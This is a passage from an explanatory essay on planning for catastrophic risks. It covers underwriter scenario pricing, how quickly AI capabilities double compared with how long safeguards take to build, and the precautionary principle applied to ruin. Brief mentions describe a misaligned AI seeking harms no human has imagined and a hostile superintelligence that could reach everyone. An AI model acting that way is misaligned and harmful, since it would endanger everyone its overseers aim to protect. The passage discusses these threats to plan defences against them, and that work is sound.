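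The paper's mathematical model treats catastrophes of each kind as arriving at random at a constant rate λ, with an average loss ξ, so the expected loss per year is λξ. An analyst who doesn't take part in the exercise notices only a share π of the imagined risk and underestimates it by

(1 − π)λξ.

A scenario with a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion loss has an expected loss of $200 million a year. If π is a quarter, the analyst misses $150 million of that.

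The model shows that stories help if the underwriters are roughly right, but whether they are is the point in dispute. It measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' own estimate, and in its main version the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are too anxious, and find that a sceptical group could correct an alarmist story while an anxious one could make matters worse.

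The model also assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make the next more likely, that rounds of speculation are independent, and that the decision-maker is neutral about risk. Carpenter and colleagues themselves doubt some of these assumptions, because attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new method, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. They also suggest keeping some of the stories secret, because a misaligned AI system might prefer harms that no human has imagined.

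They say the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it. A trial could give the same story to several independent teams of underwriters. If their estimates differed by a factor of 100, publishing the average would hide the disagreement. The teams could also price smaller AI incidents likely within a year or two, following Ord and colleagues' advice to test a risk model on smaller and more common disasters. The stories could be useful even if the probabilities are worthless, because a good story shows where somebody could have stopped the attack.

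### No second attempt, and too little time

Writing stories and running simulations is cheap, but neither protects anyone until a government acts on the results. Reducing fragility costs money immediately but often helps against several dangers. For example, a hospital can buy generators that will work after a storm or a cyberattack. An adaptive plan postpones the largest expenses and may avoid them altogether if the danger turns out to be small. However, it requires paying for decades of monitoring and, in London's case, keeping land free for a barrier that may never be built.

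The differences are greater for a catastrophe that allows no second attempt. The Thames planners can revise their dates after a bad winter, but people planning against human extinction would have to learn everything beforehand, from the drivers and from near-accidents. Robust decision-making runs into the problem of the extra expert, because a single model in which everyone dies can outweigh all the others. Underwriters have no past claims to learn from.

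Reducing fragility can still help with some global catastrophes. Cooke mentions island refuges, which would keep some people out of reach of certain hazards. A hostile superintelligent AI might reach everyone, so for that case he suggests asking which steps led from a world without the hazard to one exposed to it, and where somebody could have intervened.

The other difficulty is how fast the cause can grow. The sea rises slowly enough for a government to spend 15 years building a wall. But suppose a dangerous AI capability doubles every four months and new safeguards take a year to build. The capability grows eightfold in that year, so work has to start when it is at one eighth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every three months, work has to start at one sixteenth, which means a one-month error in the doubling time halves the threshold. A threshold set low enough to be safe will produce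 many false alarms. A developer can respond faster by preparing safeguards in advance, as in the if-then commitments. If that is still too slow, the protection has to be in place all the time.

### Precaution and its dangers

Permanent protection can mean forbidding an activity until someone shows that it is safe, which is the strict form of the precautionary principle. Governments agreed to a milder version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

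Taleb and four co-authors argued for strict precaution in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), but only against ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread everywhere. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that later gains can make up for a loss, but there are no later gains after ruin. Small risks of ruin also add up, so an activity with a 0.1% chance of ruin each year has a 63% chance of causing it within a thousand years. Uncertainty about the models strengthens their case because it makes ruin harder to rule out.

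"The Precautionary Principle", a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, applies the principle to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, because the effects of a nuclear accident stay fairly local. Many biologists disagree with including the crops. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2016 that there was no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than foods from other crops. A strict rule against ruin still requires somebody to judge which activities could plausibly cause it.

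Others worry that the principle would prohibit almost anything, since anyone can claim that a project might destroy the world. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The reply is fair, since even the sceptics' 0.12% is about one in 830.

A more damaging objection, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that precautions have risks of their own, so a rule against every serious risk would forbid the precautions too. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that the shutdown raised electricity prices, which led people to use less heating, and that the additional deaths in cold weather outnumbered the deaths in the accident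 itself. Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that a horrific AI scenario doesn't by itself justify the strictest rule, and that any exercise that includes one should also consider how people would respond.

The objection is weaker against precaution that applies only to ruin, because the harm from ruin can be so much greater than the harm from precaution. Suppose that delaying a new AI system by a year would lead to a million deaths because medicines would arrive later, and that the system might kill all eight billion people. The delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. The worried group and the sceptics could both accept that calculation and still disagree about whether a delay would lower the risk at all, because less careful developers might use the year to catch up.
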